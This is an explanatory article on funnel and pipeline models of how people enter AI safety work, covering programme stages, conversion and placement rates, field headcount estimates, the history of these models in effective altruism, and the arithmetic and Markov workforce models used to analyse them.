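# Funnel and Pipeline Models of How People Enter AI Safety Work

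## What are funnel and pipeline models of entry into AI safety?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, for instance from people losing control of very capable systems. The field is young, and no degree or licence leads into it the way medical school leads into medicine. Many newcomers enter through online courses, student groups, weekend events and fellowships. The people who set these up call their work field-building. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines this as developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety.

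Funnel and pipeline models describe how people go from first hearing about AI safety to working in the field full time. Both divide the route into stages, such as taking an introductory course or holding a fellowship. In the funnel model, many people enter at the top and fewer remain at each later stage. The pipeline model treats the same stages as a channel that trains workers and delivers them to employers, and it describes the people who drop out as leaks. Much AI safety field-building grew out of the effective altruism movement, and a charity in that movement, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had drawn a similar funnel for its own community years earlier.

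The funnel and pipeline models fit the same numbers but lead people to different fixes. Suppose 1,000 people start a course and 20 of them end up in jobs in the field. Someone using the funnel model expects most of the other 980 to leave along the way, so if the field needs 40 workers, the obvious step is to recruit 2,000 people for the course. Someone using the pipeline model tries to find out where the 980 went, and looks for a missing training course, bad advice or a selection process that rejected good candidates. Neither model explains why people leave.

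Field-builders use both words, often for the same thing. Gen Stream, a small London programme for early-career generalists (people who do operations, management or field-building rather than research), describes the "top of the funnel" as underserved and places itself there. 80,000 Hours prefers "pipeline", and warns would-be field-builders that their work lacks one. An aspiring researcher can take machine learning classes and then apply for well-known fellowships, but field-building has too many kinds of role and too few training programmes to have a standard route.

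### The usual stages

Roman Ross's map of the AI safety talent pipeline has four stages: hearing of the problem, caring enough to consider working on it, gaining skills, and choosing a job. Ross lists programmes and possible leaks at each stage. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), Ross worked on the pipeline as a whole during the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists in Berkeley run by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, in the summer of 2026.

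People hear of the problem through videos, podcasts, books, blogs, student groups, protests and friends. Some organisers target a particular audience. Chanden Climaco, another of the residents, and Saul Munn invited 40 top competitive debaters, half of them national champions, to a weekend in August 2026 with talks by staff of AI companies and of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. The most basic leak at this stage is that a viewer watches a video about AI risk, takes an interest, and never learns where to read more or whom to ask. Technical language on forums also puts newcomers off. Student groups struggle to find new leaders, and some of their introductory courses are too dull to win over the people they most want. Ross blames this dullness for a personal delay of several months.

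The next part of the map covers what moves people from knowing about a danger to wanting to spend a career on it, mostly conferences, retreats, local groups and career advisers. One example is Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event that two other residents scheduled for September 2026. It was for experienced professionals in fields such as law, finance and cybersecurity, who would meet people already in AI safety, work out where their experience might be useful and hear about grants for changing career. Some people never get to any event, and Ross does not know why. Others get poor advice. Friends of Ross's lost time because the mentor on their introductory course could not tell them where to go next.

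People usually gain skills through a research fellowship, in which newcomers do supervised research for weeks or months. Kairos runs one called SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which it describes as the largest research training programme in the field. Ross sees two leaks at this stage. The first is that rejected applicants get discouraged and stop applying, often because they aimed too high too early. Someone with no experience has little chance at MATS, one of the most selective fellowships, and would do better to start with an introductory course and then SPAR. The second is that some accepted applicants care little about catastrophic risk, and after the training may prefer a job at an AI company to one at a safety research organisation.

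The next stage is taking a job. One difficulty here is that people choose the work they have already trained for and tend to stay in it. The Longitude DC Intensive, which also came out of the residency, works against this by taking 15 technical AI safety professionals to Washington for eight days to explore careers in US policy. One leak at this stage is "fellowship hopping", in which people move from one fellowship to the next without ever taking a permanent post. Ross finds this puzzling, since most of them are applying for jobs and failing to get them, which suggests they are waiting for a job rather than choosing to stay in fellowships.

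This is one person's model, based on conversations and forum posts, and Ross has several doubts about it. Many field-builders agree about some of the leaks, but others are speculation by people who have run or attended programmes, and Ross mostly doesn't say how large the leaks are or how easy they would be to fix. The model can make people seem like material to push through a machine. It may also strike outsiders as cultish, although Ross notes that the path from school to university to internship to job is fairly similar. Finally, it may teach newcomers that the goal is to get a job, when the purpose of the job is to reduce the risk.

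The map also places some programmes at more than one stage. Student groups appear both where people first hear of the problem and where they come to care about it, and 80,000 Hours appears at three of the four stages. The stages are therefore better suited to classifying activities than programmes. They also give little information about the order in which any one person encounters them, a point critics of the model emphasise.

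### Conversion, acceptance and placement rates

Three rates can be used to measure movement through these stages. A conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. An acceptance rate is the share of applicants a programme admits. A placement rate is the share of a programme's former participants who work in the field at a later date. Most problems with these rates come from their denominators.

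BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety. It has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and according to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. That is about 14%, but the rate is hard to interpret because "reached" might mean everyone who enrolled or only those who finished, who are almost certainly a smaller and more motivated group. Some of the 1,000 may also have had such a job before they took the course.

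The period over which conversion is measured matters as much. If enrolment has been growing, a large share of the 7,000 are recent students who have had little time to find work, so the overall rate will be lower than the rate for older classes. Programme schedules make this worse. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes that were open to outsiders in November 2026 and notes that most run once or twice a year, with short application windows, and that many winter cohorts had already closed. Someone who finishes a course in October and is waiting for the next round would count as a loss in a survey taken at Christmas. A usable conversion rate covers one starting group over a stated period, such as everyone who completed a course in spring 2025 over the following eighteen months.

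Acceptance rates resemble the conversion rates in a funnel, but they reflect how many places a program has and how high its standards are. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what field-builders had published about hiring and training, puts the rate at many research fellowships below 3%. This does not mean that 97% of applicants lost interest, or even that 97% failed to get in anywhere, because a keen applicant applies to several fellowships and is counted each time. Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so the low rates are not due only to a shortage of places.

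Placement rates are hard to interpret because "working in AI safety" can mean different things. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Unlike many such figures, this one has a clear starting group, but a reader still has to know whether the 80% includes an engineer at an AI company who spends half the week on safety, a graduate student, or someone on yet another fellowship. In Ross's view, some of the people who went to AI companies have leaked out of the pipeline, but a programme that counts every safety team at those companies would record the same people as successes.

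### Three kinds of drop-off

Drop-off is the share of people at a stage who do not reach the next one. It lumps together people who wanted to continue but were turned away, people who lost interest, and people who left for other useful work. Suppose 100 people finish a course and 20 go on to a fellowship. The other 80 might be 60 rejected applicants and 20 people who never applied, or they might be 20 rejected applicants, 30 people who got bored and 30 who took government jobs in technology policy. The conversion rate is 20% either way. In the first case the organisers would want more fellowship places or better selection, and in the second they might review the course or do nothing.

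Rejection is the easiest of these to count, since programmes keep lists of applicants, and some of it is deliberate. 80,000 Hours argues that the best people in the field are far more productive than the rest, which would mean that rejecting many applicants does little harm as long as the right people are accepted. Żurek doubts that they reliably are, because even good assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and staff facing thousands of applications can spend little time on each. Rejection need not be final. One mid-career grantmaker had known vaguely about AI safety for years but got serious about it after seeing a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving. A former classmate who worked there encouraged the grantmaker to apply and sent links to organisations that give career advice. After Coefficient Giving rejected the application, the grantmaker began to explore the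 links and eventually completed an introductory course. The grantmaker says those later steps would have been very unlikely without the classmate, who also kept in touch after the rejection.

Loss of interest is much harder to see, because people who drift away seldom answer surveys. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who do are hard to survey, so this is closer to a hunch than a finding. Loss of interest is also hard to distinguish from rejection. Someone who is turned down by four fellowships and takes an ordinary software job because they need an income is still interested in AI safety, and perhaps still able to work on it, but in most records they will look the same as someone who stopped caring.

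Someone who leaves a pipeline for other useful work may or may not count as a loss, depending on where the pipeline is meant to end. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship for students who organise AI safety groups at universities. Most participants so far have gone on to research, although their experience would suit them for field-building. An organisation short of field-builders has reason to regret this, but it is a success for the field as a whole, and a count of "people who entered AI safety" would show no drop-off.

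Telling the three apart requires knowing whether each person applied for the next step, whether they got an offer, and what they do now. Programmes mostly keep the first two in separate spreadsheets. Talent Commons, a shared directory that Bryan Sukidi has been building at Kairos, would combine records from many programmes and hiring rounds, covering applicants and participants who consent. It is meant for recruitment, but the same records could show how many of one programme's rejected applicants later turn up in another.

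### How many people work in the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the best recent estimate of how many people work in AI safety, about 1,100 full-time equivalents as of September 2025. Roughly 600 are in technical research and 500 in everything else, chiefly policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese put the total at 400 in 2022. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, from 80,000 Hours, gave about the same figure in 2023, with a range of 200 to 1,000 and perhaps 800 more people in supporting roles. In 2017 there were a few dozen people in the field.

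McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations and the other list has 45. Readers pointed out errors in both directions. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese listed with 25 people, thought that maybe a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research, a safety research group, appears in the technical list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A larger problem is that the lists leave out academics and engineers who do safety research at institutions that do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that the figure measures employment at AI safety organisations and is a proxy for the size of the field. The true number is probably higher. In the spring of 2026, Żurek could find no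 reliable estimate for that year.

The number of people counted as working on safety at AI companies depends heavily on the definition. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, gives a count of about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with some 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese's lists have 105 people at the first three companies combined, including 25 at OpenAI. Six months of hiring could hardly explain the eightfold gap at OpenAI, so the two counts must define safety work differently.

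The same uncertainty affects the rates. BlueDot counts nearly 1,000 former students in full-time roles, almost as many as the 1,100 people McAleese found in the entire field in 2025, which is hard to believe unless BlueDot includes more kinds of job. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. If four fifths of them stayed in the field, as MATS reports of its own alumni, they would outnumber everyone McAleese found. Some are surely counted more than once because they do several fellowships, and others already worked in the field. To explain the rest of the gap, either the field must be much larger than 1,100 people or most fellowships must place a far smaller share of their fellows than MATS does.

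## Where did funnel thinking come from?

The funnel began as a way to plan sales. A business starts with many people who might want its product, persuades some of them to read about it, persuades some of those to buy, and then tries to turn buyers into repeat customers. Each step calls for different work. An interesting blog may bring people to a website, but someone about to pay needs answers to last-minute worries and an easy way to pay. The funnel also helps a business decide where to put its effort. If the payment page is excellent but nobody visits the site, the business should work on attracting visitors.

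The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) borrowed this picture in 2018 to plan its own projects, but noted that community members, unlike most customers, deal with each other and influence how involved others become. CEA concluded that people at every stage needed an accurate understanding of effective altruism, because they would pass on whatever version they had picked up. One misinformed member can put off many newcomers.

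### CEA's circles, funnel and three factors

CEA had already named some stages that a funnel could use. In *The Concentric Circles model*, it sorted people by engagement, which it defined as a mixture of sympathy with the movement's ideas, willingness to devote resources to them, and time spent with the community. The outermost circle is the audience, who have not yet come across the ideas but might like them. Followers have spent a couple of hours on the ideas, perhaps by reading a newsletter. Participants have spent a couple of days and begun to act, for instance by using the movement's research to choose a charity. Contributors have spent weeks or months and are willing to make significant sacrifices, and some have run a local group or interned at an organisation. Core members have dedicated their careers to doing good, and leaders run the main organisations or shape the movement's thinking.

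The circles only describe people. The funnel was CEA's plan for moving them inward, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* explains that the circles are what the funnel looks like from above. The same overview summarises a three-factor model of how much good a person does:

impact = resources × dedication × realization

Resources include money, skills and contacts. Dedication is how much of these a person devotes to helping others, and realization is roughly how well they use what they devote. Because the factors multiply, a very dedicated student with no skills or money may achieve little, and so may a billionaire who gives nothing away. CEA thought differences in resources and circumstances could make some people many orders of magnitude more influential than others.

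Using the funnel, CEA decided to concentrate on turning contributors into core members. It believed many contributors were willing and able to work full time on major problems and lacked only skills and contacts. Another of its models supported the same decision. In that model, mass media reach many people but strip ideas of their nuance, so CEA preferred to spread ideas in person and in detailed writing. CEA based the decision on its judgement of where the largest gains were and gave no conversion rates to support it.

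Student groups soon copied the approach. In *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19*, O'Keefe proposed judging each of a Harvard group's activities by whether it would move people further down the funnel. Talks and student fairs would give newcomers a taste of the ideas, one-to-one conversations would follow, and social events and career planning would keep the most committed people involved. The group would spend less effort persuading students to pledge money to charity. Following CEA's advice, O'Keefe thought it better to get a few people all the way through than to move everyone along one stage. Holly Elmore, who commented on a draft, worried that this made effective altruism seem like a secret society.

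### How 80,000 Hours counted career changes

80,000 Hours had been trying to measure a funnel of this kind for several years by counting "significant plan changes". Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counted 107 of them by December 2013, at a cost of about £3,500 each, including the money its staff could have donated if they had chosen careers to earn and give instead. To count, a person had to shift their confidence in some career option by at least 20 percentage points, attribute the shift to the charity, and plausibly explain how it happened. Someone who went from 55% to 75% sure of choosing medical school over law school would just meet the 20-point threshold.

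Even then, the charity suspected it was overstating its influence. About a quarter of the 107 people knew its staff personally, and many might have changed course anyway through other effective altruism groups.

80,000 Hours dropped the 20-point rule in 2015. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* explains that such shifts were hard to measure and did not match what people ordinarily mean by changing their plans. Under the new rule, a person had to report that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would do more good. This simplified the monthly count but relied on people knowing why they had changed their plans. The charity left the harder question of what they would have done otherwise to a separate evaluation every year or two.

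A plain count also gave a small change the same weight as a large one. From October 2015 the charity therefore scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10, as 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) describes. Taking a pledge to give to charity typically scored 1, while moving to a highly effective organisation, largely because of 80,000 Hours, scored 10. The charity had recorded 453 changes by the end of 2015. The yearly figures later changed because staff transferred a case to a later year if the person went on to make a bigger change then. This probably partly explains why the charity first reported 353 new changes for 2015 and two years later gave the figure as 245.

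By 2017 the charity could publish something close to a complete funnel. These figures for one month come from 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017):

| Stage, September 2017 | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visitors to the website | 162,640 | – |
| Readers who spent at least five minutes on a career or problem article | 3,042 | 2% |
| Applicants for coaching | 225 | 7% |
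| Applicants the charity most wanted to coach | 43 | 19% |
| People coached | 41 | 95% |
| Changes scoring 10 that the charity expected within 18 months | 8 | 20% |

The rates measure different things. The fall from 225 to 43, for example, reflects the charity's selection of applicants, not a loss of interest among them. The table also combines people who arrived at different times. On average, about two years passed between someone's first use of the website and a change that scored 10, so people reporting such changes in 2017 had typically arrived in 2015, when the site had about a third of its 2017 traffic.

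The scores nevertheless shaped what the charity did. In 2016 the number of changes scoring 1 more than tripled, while the number scoring 10 grew by only 73%, so staff decided the shortage was further down the funnel. They stopped giving workshops and put two people on individual coaching. Changes scoring 10 rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017. CEA used much the same reasoning when it decided to focus on contributors.

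The charity also added scores of 100 and 1,000 for the few changes it judged to be worth far more than 10. This made the total depend on a handful of people. In 2017, one change scored at 1,000 added more to the total than all 632 changes scored at 1, so a mistake about one person could outweigh hundreds of correct entries.

In 2019, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, followed up with some of the people behind the biggest changes and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some said the charity had played a much smaller role than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the charity had overstated its effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. The charity then adopted a stricter standard, and five changes that had scored 100 or more did not meet it. The overstatement was greatest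 for people who already had ties to effective altruism, a bias the charity had suspected in its first count.

The charity also abandoned the scores because staff had applied them inconsistently and many donors did not find them useful. It replaced them with two systems, one that applied set criteria to a wide range of changes and another that examined the most valuable ones in depth. Neither produced a number the charity could use the way a business uses revenue. The staff member who had run its evaluations later wrote that the in-depth measure lagged by years, took hundreds of hours to prepare, and depended on judgements that colleagues often disagreed about.

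### Nash's objection

David Nash, an organiser in London, argued in 2019 that many people running local groups had confused engagement with impact. They took CEA's funnel to mean that people who attended many events or worked at effective altruism organisations did the most good, and they planned activities to produce more such people. CEA had warned that its circles did not measure impact. It gave the example of Bill Gates, who has probably done more good than nearly everyone in the movement but is not in its core because he has had little to do with the community in person. The three-factor model helps explain this difference, since moving inward may make someone more dedicated, and perhaps better at choosing what to do, but does not by itself give them Gates's resources.

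Nash imagined that 10% of the people interested in effective altruism belonged to its community and the other 90% to a wider network. The network included busy professionals, some senior in government, universities or business, who might want advice about a donation or career change once every few years. If the average person in each group did the same amount of good, the network would do nine times as much in total as the community. The network would still do more in total if the average community member did two or three times as much good as the average person in the network.

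On these proportions, the community does more good in total than the network once its members average more than nine times as much. One reader thought the true ratio was at least ten. Another cited the 80,000 Hours scores as a sign that people in the movement believed in differences of a hundredfold or more, but those scores estimated how much the charity had changed someone's career, which accounted for much of their spread. Nash called the proportions loose assumptions, and nobody in the exchange had measured the ratio. His objection therefore shows that organisers had no good reason to assume the core did most of the good, but not that the network did more. Agarwalla and Khandelwal made a related complaint, that the funnel implies a single direct route for every dedicated person.

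Nash wanted organisers to offer people in the network what they were looking for, such as career ideas or one to three useful contacts, and to build more groups around professions and causes. Effective altruism could then incubate a cause until it became a separate field with its own organisations, conferences and newsletters. One reader feared that people who joined a group for one cause would find it harder to change their minds about which cause mattered most.

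### From effective altruism to AI safety

AI safety was already part of the funnel in 2017, when it was 80,000 Hours' largest focus area. The charity's article on AI risk ended with an offer of help for readers who wanted to work on the problem, which brought in one or two excellent coaching candidates a month. By its own count, more than 15 people were preparing for technical safety research at graduate school because of 80,000 Hours. Over half of the people it had steered towards technical safety were in their early to mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew of effective altruism without being active in it.

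The field lacked a course. In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a reading group. Beginners came, could not follow the papers and left, while experienced members had to keep explaining the basics. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a curriculum, and the organisers tried it out on leaders of local groups in early 2021. That summer they opened the course online. They expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. The intake had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The course later became the basis of BlueDot Impact.

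The course's organisers took its format of weekly small-group discussions from effective altruism's introductory programmes. They described the course as a missing part of a "talent pipeline" from popular books or videos on AI risk to current research. Researchers in science education had long used the same image, writing about a leaky pipeline.

Universities could now run the course themselves. *AI safety university groups* counted 16 groups with substantial AI safety activities in 2022, rising to about 30 by that November, compared with more than 80 effective altruism groups. Most of the 16 were effective altruism clubs that had added AI safety to their programme. Separate clubs had an advantage in recruiting, since computer science students would not connect the name "effective altruism" with computers. According to *The Tree of Life*, Stanford's effective altruism group spent a year holding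 more events on AI before some of its organisers planned a separate group. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a reading group of about 15 students at the two universities became two large organisations in three months. But MIT's programmes had poor retention, and the organisers thought they had put too much into introductory courses and too little into activities for experienced members.

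An organiser who had worked with both AI safety and effective altruism groups argued for AI safety groups in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (CB is community building). With similar publicity, AI safety programmes at MIT drew about five times as many applications as effective altruism programmes, and the gap was wider among students with relevant achievements. Graduate students and professors were also more willing to take part. The organiser conceded that applications are an early sign and that effective altruism groups had a longer record of changing people's careers.

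The move also changed the last stage of the funnel. The core of effective altruism had room for almost anyone, because a person could join it by earning money and giving it away. In AI safety the last stage was usually a job, and jobs were scarce. During the debate over these new groups, one forum writer estimated that fewer than 1% of a student group's members would find work in the field, and argued that organisers should recruit a few suitable people instead of building a community. A Georgia Tech organiser replied that general AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Another worry was that some graduates who could not find safety jobs were taking jobs making AI more capable.

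### Did the pipeline come to work well?

*How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) divides this history into three periods. Before 2016, writers established why AI safety mattered and which work might help. From about 2016 to 2021, those writers and their keenest supporters began working on the problem directly, gaining skills and building organisations even where their research had little effect. From 2022, AI attracted wide attention, and programmes such as MATS and BlueDot could turn interested newcomers into AI safety workers. Acelas calls this period "talent conversion".

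Conversion began before 2022, as the graduate students of 2017 show, but its scale has since increased. The field added perhaps 70 people a year from 2017 to 2022, and more than 200 a year from then until September 2025. Its percentage growth slowed from roughly 50% a year to under 40%, though the 2017 count is rough and rapid percentage growth is easier from a small base.

How well this works depends partly on what it is compared with. One reader told Acelas that a field of fewer than 1,000 people was not a success. Acelas replied that research on AI sentience probably had fewer than 100 people and would be lucky to reach 1,000.

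It is harder to show that the pipeline caused the growth. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made many more people aware of AI, and some would have entered safety work without a course or fellowship. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building, cites surveys and conversations in which people now in the field credit earlier programmes with large effects on their careers. This is evidence that the programmes mattered to those people, but it leaves out everyone who tried to enter and failed, and it relies on the kind of self-report that misled 80,000 Hours.

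Other evidence, including the fellowship hopping that Ross describes in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, suggests that the pipeline attracts people better than it places them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to join the field, along with seven leaders of organisations and recruitment specialists. It concludes that the field's call for more people has been answered. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, and all 18 were still trying to get in, so the interviews cannot show what share of such people succeed.

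## What follows from the arithmetic of a funnel?

In the simplest funnel, the number of people who enter the field is the number reached at the top, multiplied by the conversion rate at each stage:

entrants = people reached × first rate × second rate × … × last rate

In an invented example, field-builders reach 10,000 people with videos and talks. Of these, 10% (1,000 people) start an introductory course, and 20% of those who start it (200) apply to a research fellowship. The fellowship admits 10% of its applicants (20), and 75% of its fellows (15) get jobs in AI safety.

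Because the rates multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. The field-builders could reach 11,000 people, raise the share who start the course from 10% to 11%, or raise the share of fellows who find jobs from 75% to 82.5%. Each change gives an average of 16.5 entrants. The formula therefore gives no reason to favor the course stage over the job stage, even though the course stage loses 90% of people and the job stage loses 25%.

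The stages differ in how far their rates can rise. The job rate can go up by at most a third, which would give 20 entrants. The course rate could in theory go up tenfold, which would give 150, but most people who watch a video about AI risk would probably never take a course. The Centre for Effective Altruism used its funnel to look for steps that were working less smoothly than it would like. Identifying those steps requires some idea of what rate to expect at each one, which the funnel does not provide.

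Cost matters too. Suppose £10,000 of advertising would reach another 1,000 people, while £2,000 spent on writing to course participants would raise the share who apply from 20% to 22%. Either would add 1.5 entrants, at about £6,700 per entrant for the advertising and £1,300 for the letters.

### Limits on places

The formula treats the fellowship's 10% acceptance rate as fixed, but a fellowship with 20 places admits 20 people whether 200 or 400 apply. The number admitted is the number of places or the number of suitable applicants, whichever is smaller. If the field-builders double their audience to 20,000, 2,000 people start the course and 400 apply. The acceptance rate falls to 5%, the fellowship sends out 200 more rejections, and 15 people still get jobs. The fellowship may be able to pick better people from the larger pool, but that depends on how well it selects.

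If the fellowship also doubles its places, it admits 40 people and 30 of them get jobs, provided employers have that many openings. If employers have only 15 openings, the placement rate drops to 37.5% even though the training is just as good.

British hospitals have run into such a limit. Srinivasa, Lovibond and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating the future UK consultant physician workforce in relation to projected demand* that applications for training in internal medicine rose from 2,600 in 2015 to 6,273 in 2024, while the number of places stayed at 1,600. The number of places per 100 applications therefore fell from 62 to 26. AI safety fellowships turn away an even larger share of applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applicants and 126 offers in summer 2026.

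The fellowships that Żurek found with spare places have presumably run out of applicants they consider suitable. Adding places would not help them, but reaching more people might, if they would admit some of those people.

### Extra entrants

The 15 people in the example took this route into the field, but some of them would have found another. Suppose 60% would have entered anyway. That removes nine people and leaves six. Suppose also that half of those six took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. That leaves three:

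15 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 3

If the whole effort cost £150,000, it cost £10,000 per entrant but £50,000 per extra entrant. The result also depends heavily on the 60%, which programmes can only estimate, for instance by asking participants or following up rejected applicants. A true share of 40% would mean 4.5 extra entrants, and 80% would mean 1.5.

The share of jobs that others would have filled depends on how scarce jobs are. A reader commenting on Ross's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* considered an employer with 300 to 500 applicants for each post, who may turn away many people about as capable as the one hired. Almost every hire would then displace another capable applicant. If an employer instead leaves posts empty for lack of good candidates, each suitable newcomer adds to the workforce. A forecast of a programme's effect should use the same assumption about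 jobs throughout. If employers will fill exactly 15 posts whatever happens, doubling the fellowship adds no entrants, and displacement is close to 100%.

Displacement can also pass down a chain. A candidate who loses a job to a fellow may take another job in the field, perhaps displacing someone else. The field grows only if an employer somewhere along the chain fills a post that would have stayed empty or creates a new one.

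### Average and marginal rates

The average rate describes everyone a programme has reached so far, while the marginal rate describes the next people it would reach if it grew. The two usually differ, because the keenest people tend to turn up first.

In the example, the first 10,000 people produced 15 entrants, a rate of 0.15%. Suppose the field-builders reach a second 10,000 through advertisements, and these people are less interested. Only 5% start the course and 8% of those apply, leaving 40 applicants. The fellowship has some spare places and admits four, of whom three get jobs. The average rate over all 20,000 people is now 0.09%, but the rate for the second 10,000 is 0.03%. A funder who paid for the expansion because of the original average would have expected 15 more entrants but got three.

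A larger programme can cost less per participant because it spreads its fixed costs over more people. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, an analysis for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts the budget of the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students, at $9 million, of which $1.36 million is fixed. On those figures, one more participant costs about 15% less than the average participant. The analysis also distinguishes the marginal student's ability from the average student's, so a programme's benefit need not grow in proportion to its size.

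### Time lags

When a programme is growing, the delay before people find jobs can make its conversion rate look much lower than it is. Suppose 1,000 people start in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third, and those who get jobs do so two years after starting. If 15 people from the first class start work in the third year, dividing them by that year's 4,000 starters gives a rate of just under 0.4%, although the true rate for their class was 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%.

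If intake grows by a fraction g each year and people take L years to get a job, dividing this year's hires by this year's intake understates the rate by a factor of (1 + g)<sup>L</sup>. With 50% annual growth and a two-year lag, the factor is 2.25. When intake is shrinking, the same calculation overstates the rate, so a course in decline can look as though it is improving.

Lags can also serve as an excuse for gaps that waiting won't close. Universities have sometimes explained the shortage of women among senior scientists by pointing out that current professors trained when fewer women did, so the gap should close as they retire. Thomas, Poole and Herbers (2015), in *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, modeled future faculty and found that the numbers of women and men would never become equal while the existing gaps in recruitment, retention and promotion remained.

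### When a few people do most of the work

So far every entrant has counted the same. Suppose instead that 14 of the 15 entrants each produce one unit of useful work and the other produces 36. That person then accounts for 72% of the total of 50. If a new selection process rejected that person but placed 19 of its 20 fellows in jobs, and each of the 19 produced one unit, the placement rate would rise from 75% to 95% while the total fell from 50 to 19.

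This also makes programmes hard to compare. If each entrant has a one in 15 chance of being that productive, about a third of classes of 15 will have nobody that productive, just by chance. Two equally good programmes could easily report totals of 15 and 50.

The Center for AI Safety's analysis weights roles to account for such differences, counting a professor as ten research scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, roughly a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance. The analysis starts with a one-stage funnel in which $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years. That gives 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. It then accounts for the chances of getting into a PhD programme and finding a research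 post, and for differences in ability and topic. Finally, it adjusts for productivity and for people leaving AI, and counts research as 20% less valuable for each year's delay, so a year of research done ten years from now is worth about 11% of a year done today.

These steps change the estimates greatly. For a scheme that pays undergraduates to do research, the figure starts at 560 research years per $1 million, rises to 18,000 after adjusting for ability and topic, and falls to 340 after the last adjustments. Most of the inputs were quick guesses, so the final figure alone is a poor basis for a decision. The ranking of the programmes is more reliable, because discounting cuts all their scores heavily, but it still depends on the value of later research. The university student group ranks first if later research is worth very little, and joint last if it is worth nearly as much as research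 today.

### Models that let people leave and come back

A funnel cannot represent someone who skips a stage, repeats one, or leaves and returns years later. People who plan the staffing of armies and hospitals have long used models that can. *Manpower Planning Models* (Grinold and Marshall, 1974) sets out the basic terms. A stock is the number of people in a category at the time of a count. A flow is the number who move from one category to another between two counts. The 1,100 people McAleese found working in AI safety are a stock, and the 15 who get jobs in the example are a flow.

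When a category stays the same size, the average time people spend in it equals the number of people in it divided by the number who arrive each period. If AI safety fellowships held 60 people at every half-yearly count, and 20 of them were new each time, the average stay would be three periods, or eighteen months. A rise in that average could be a sign of the fellowship hopping that worries Ross, and researchers could detect it without tracking individuals for years.

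The usual tool for this kind of planning is a Markov model, which consists mainly of a table of the chances that someone in each category will be in each other category a year later. Workforce planners have used such models since at least 1961, and Amenaghawon, Ekhosuehi and Osagiede (2023), in *Markov manpower planning models*, review the literature. An invented table for AI safety might look like this, where "away" means working or studying outside the field:

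| This year | In a fellowship next year | In a job next year | Away next year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Taking a course | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| In a fellowship | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| In a job | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Away | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Škulj, Vehovar and Štamfelj (2008), in *The Modelling of Manpower by Markov Chains*, give the standard rule for using such a table:

next year's stocks = this year's stocks × the table + new recruits

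Of 1,000 people taking the course, 20 are in fellowships a year later, 10 have gone straight into jobs and 970 are away. After another year, 34 are in jobs. Fifteen of them came through the fellowship, as the funnel describes, nine went straight into jobs and kept them, and about ten came back after a year away. The last row of the table, which covers people who are away, has small percentages but applies to a great many people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends rejection letters that help people build their skills or find a more suitable programme. Field-builders who followed this advice would change the percentages in that row.

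Movement of this kind can be hard to see in ordinary statistics. *Is there a crisis in nursing retention in New South Wales?* followed 1,059 nurses who were aged 21 to 23 in 1994. Two years later, 37% were not working as nurses in the state. That share stayed between 37% and 43% until 2000, despite a good deal of movement, because some nurses returned while others left.

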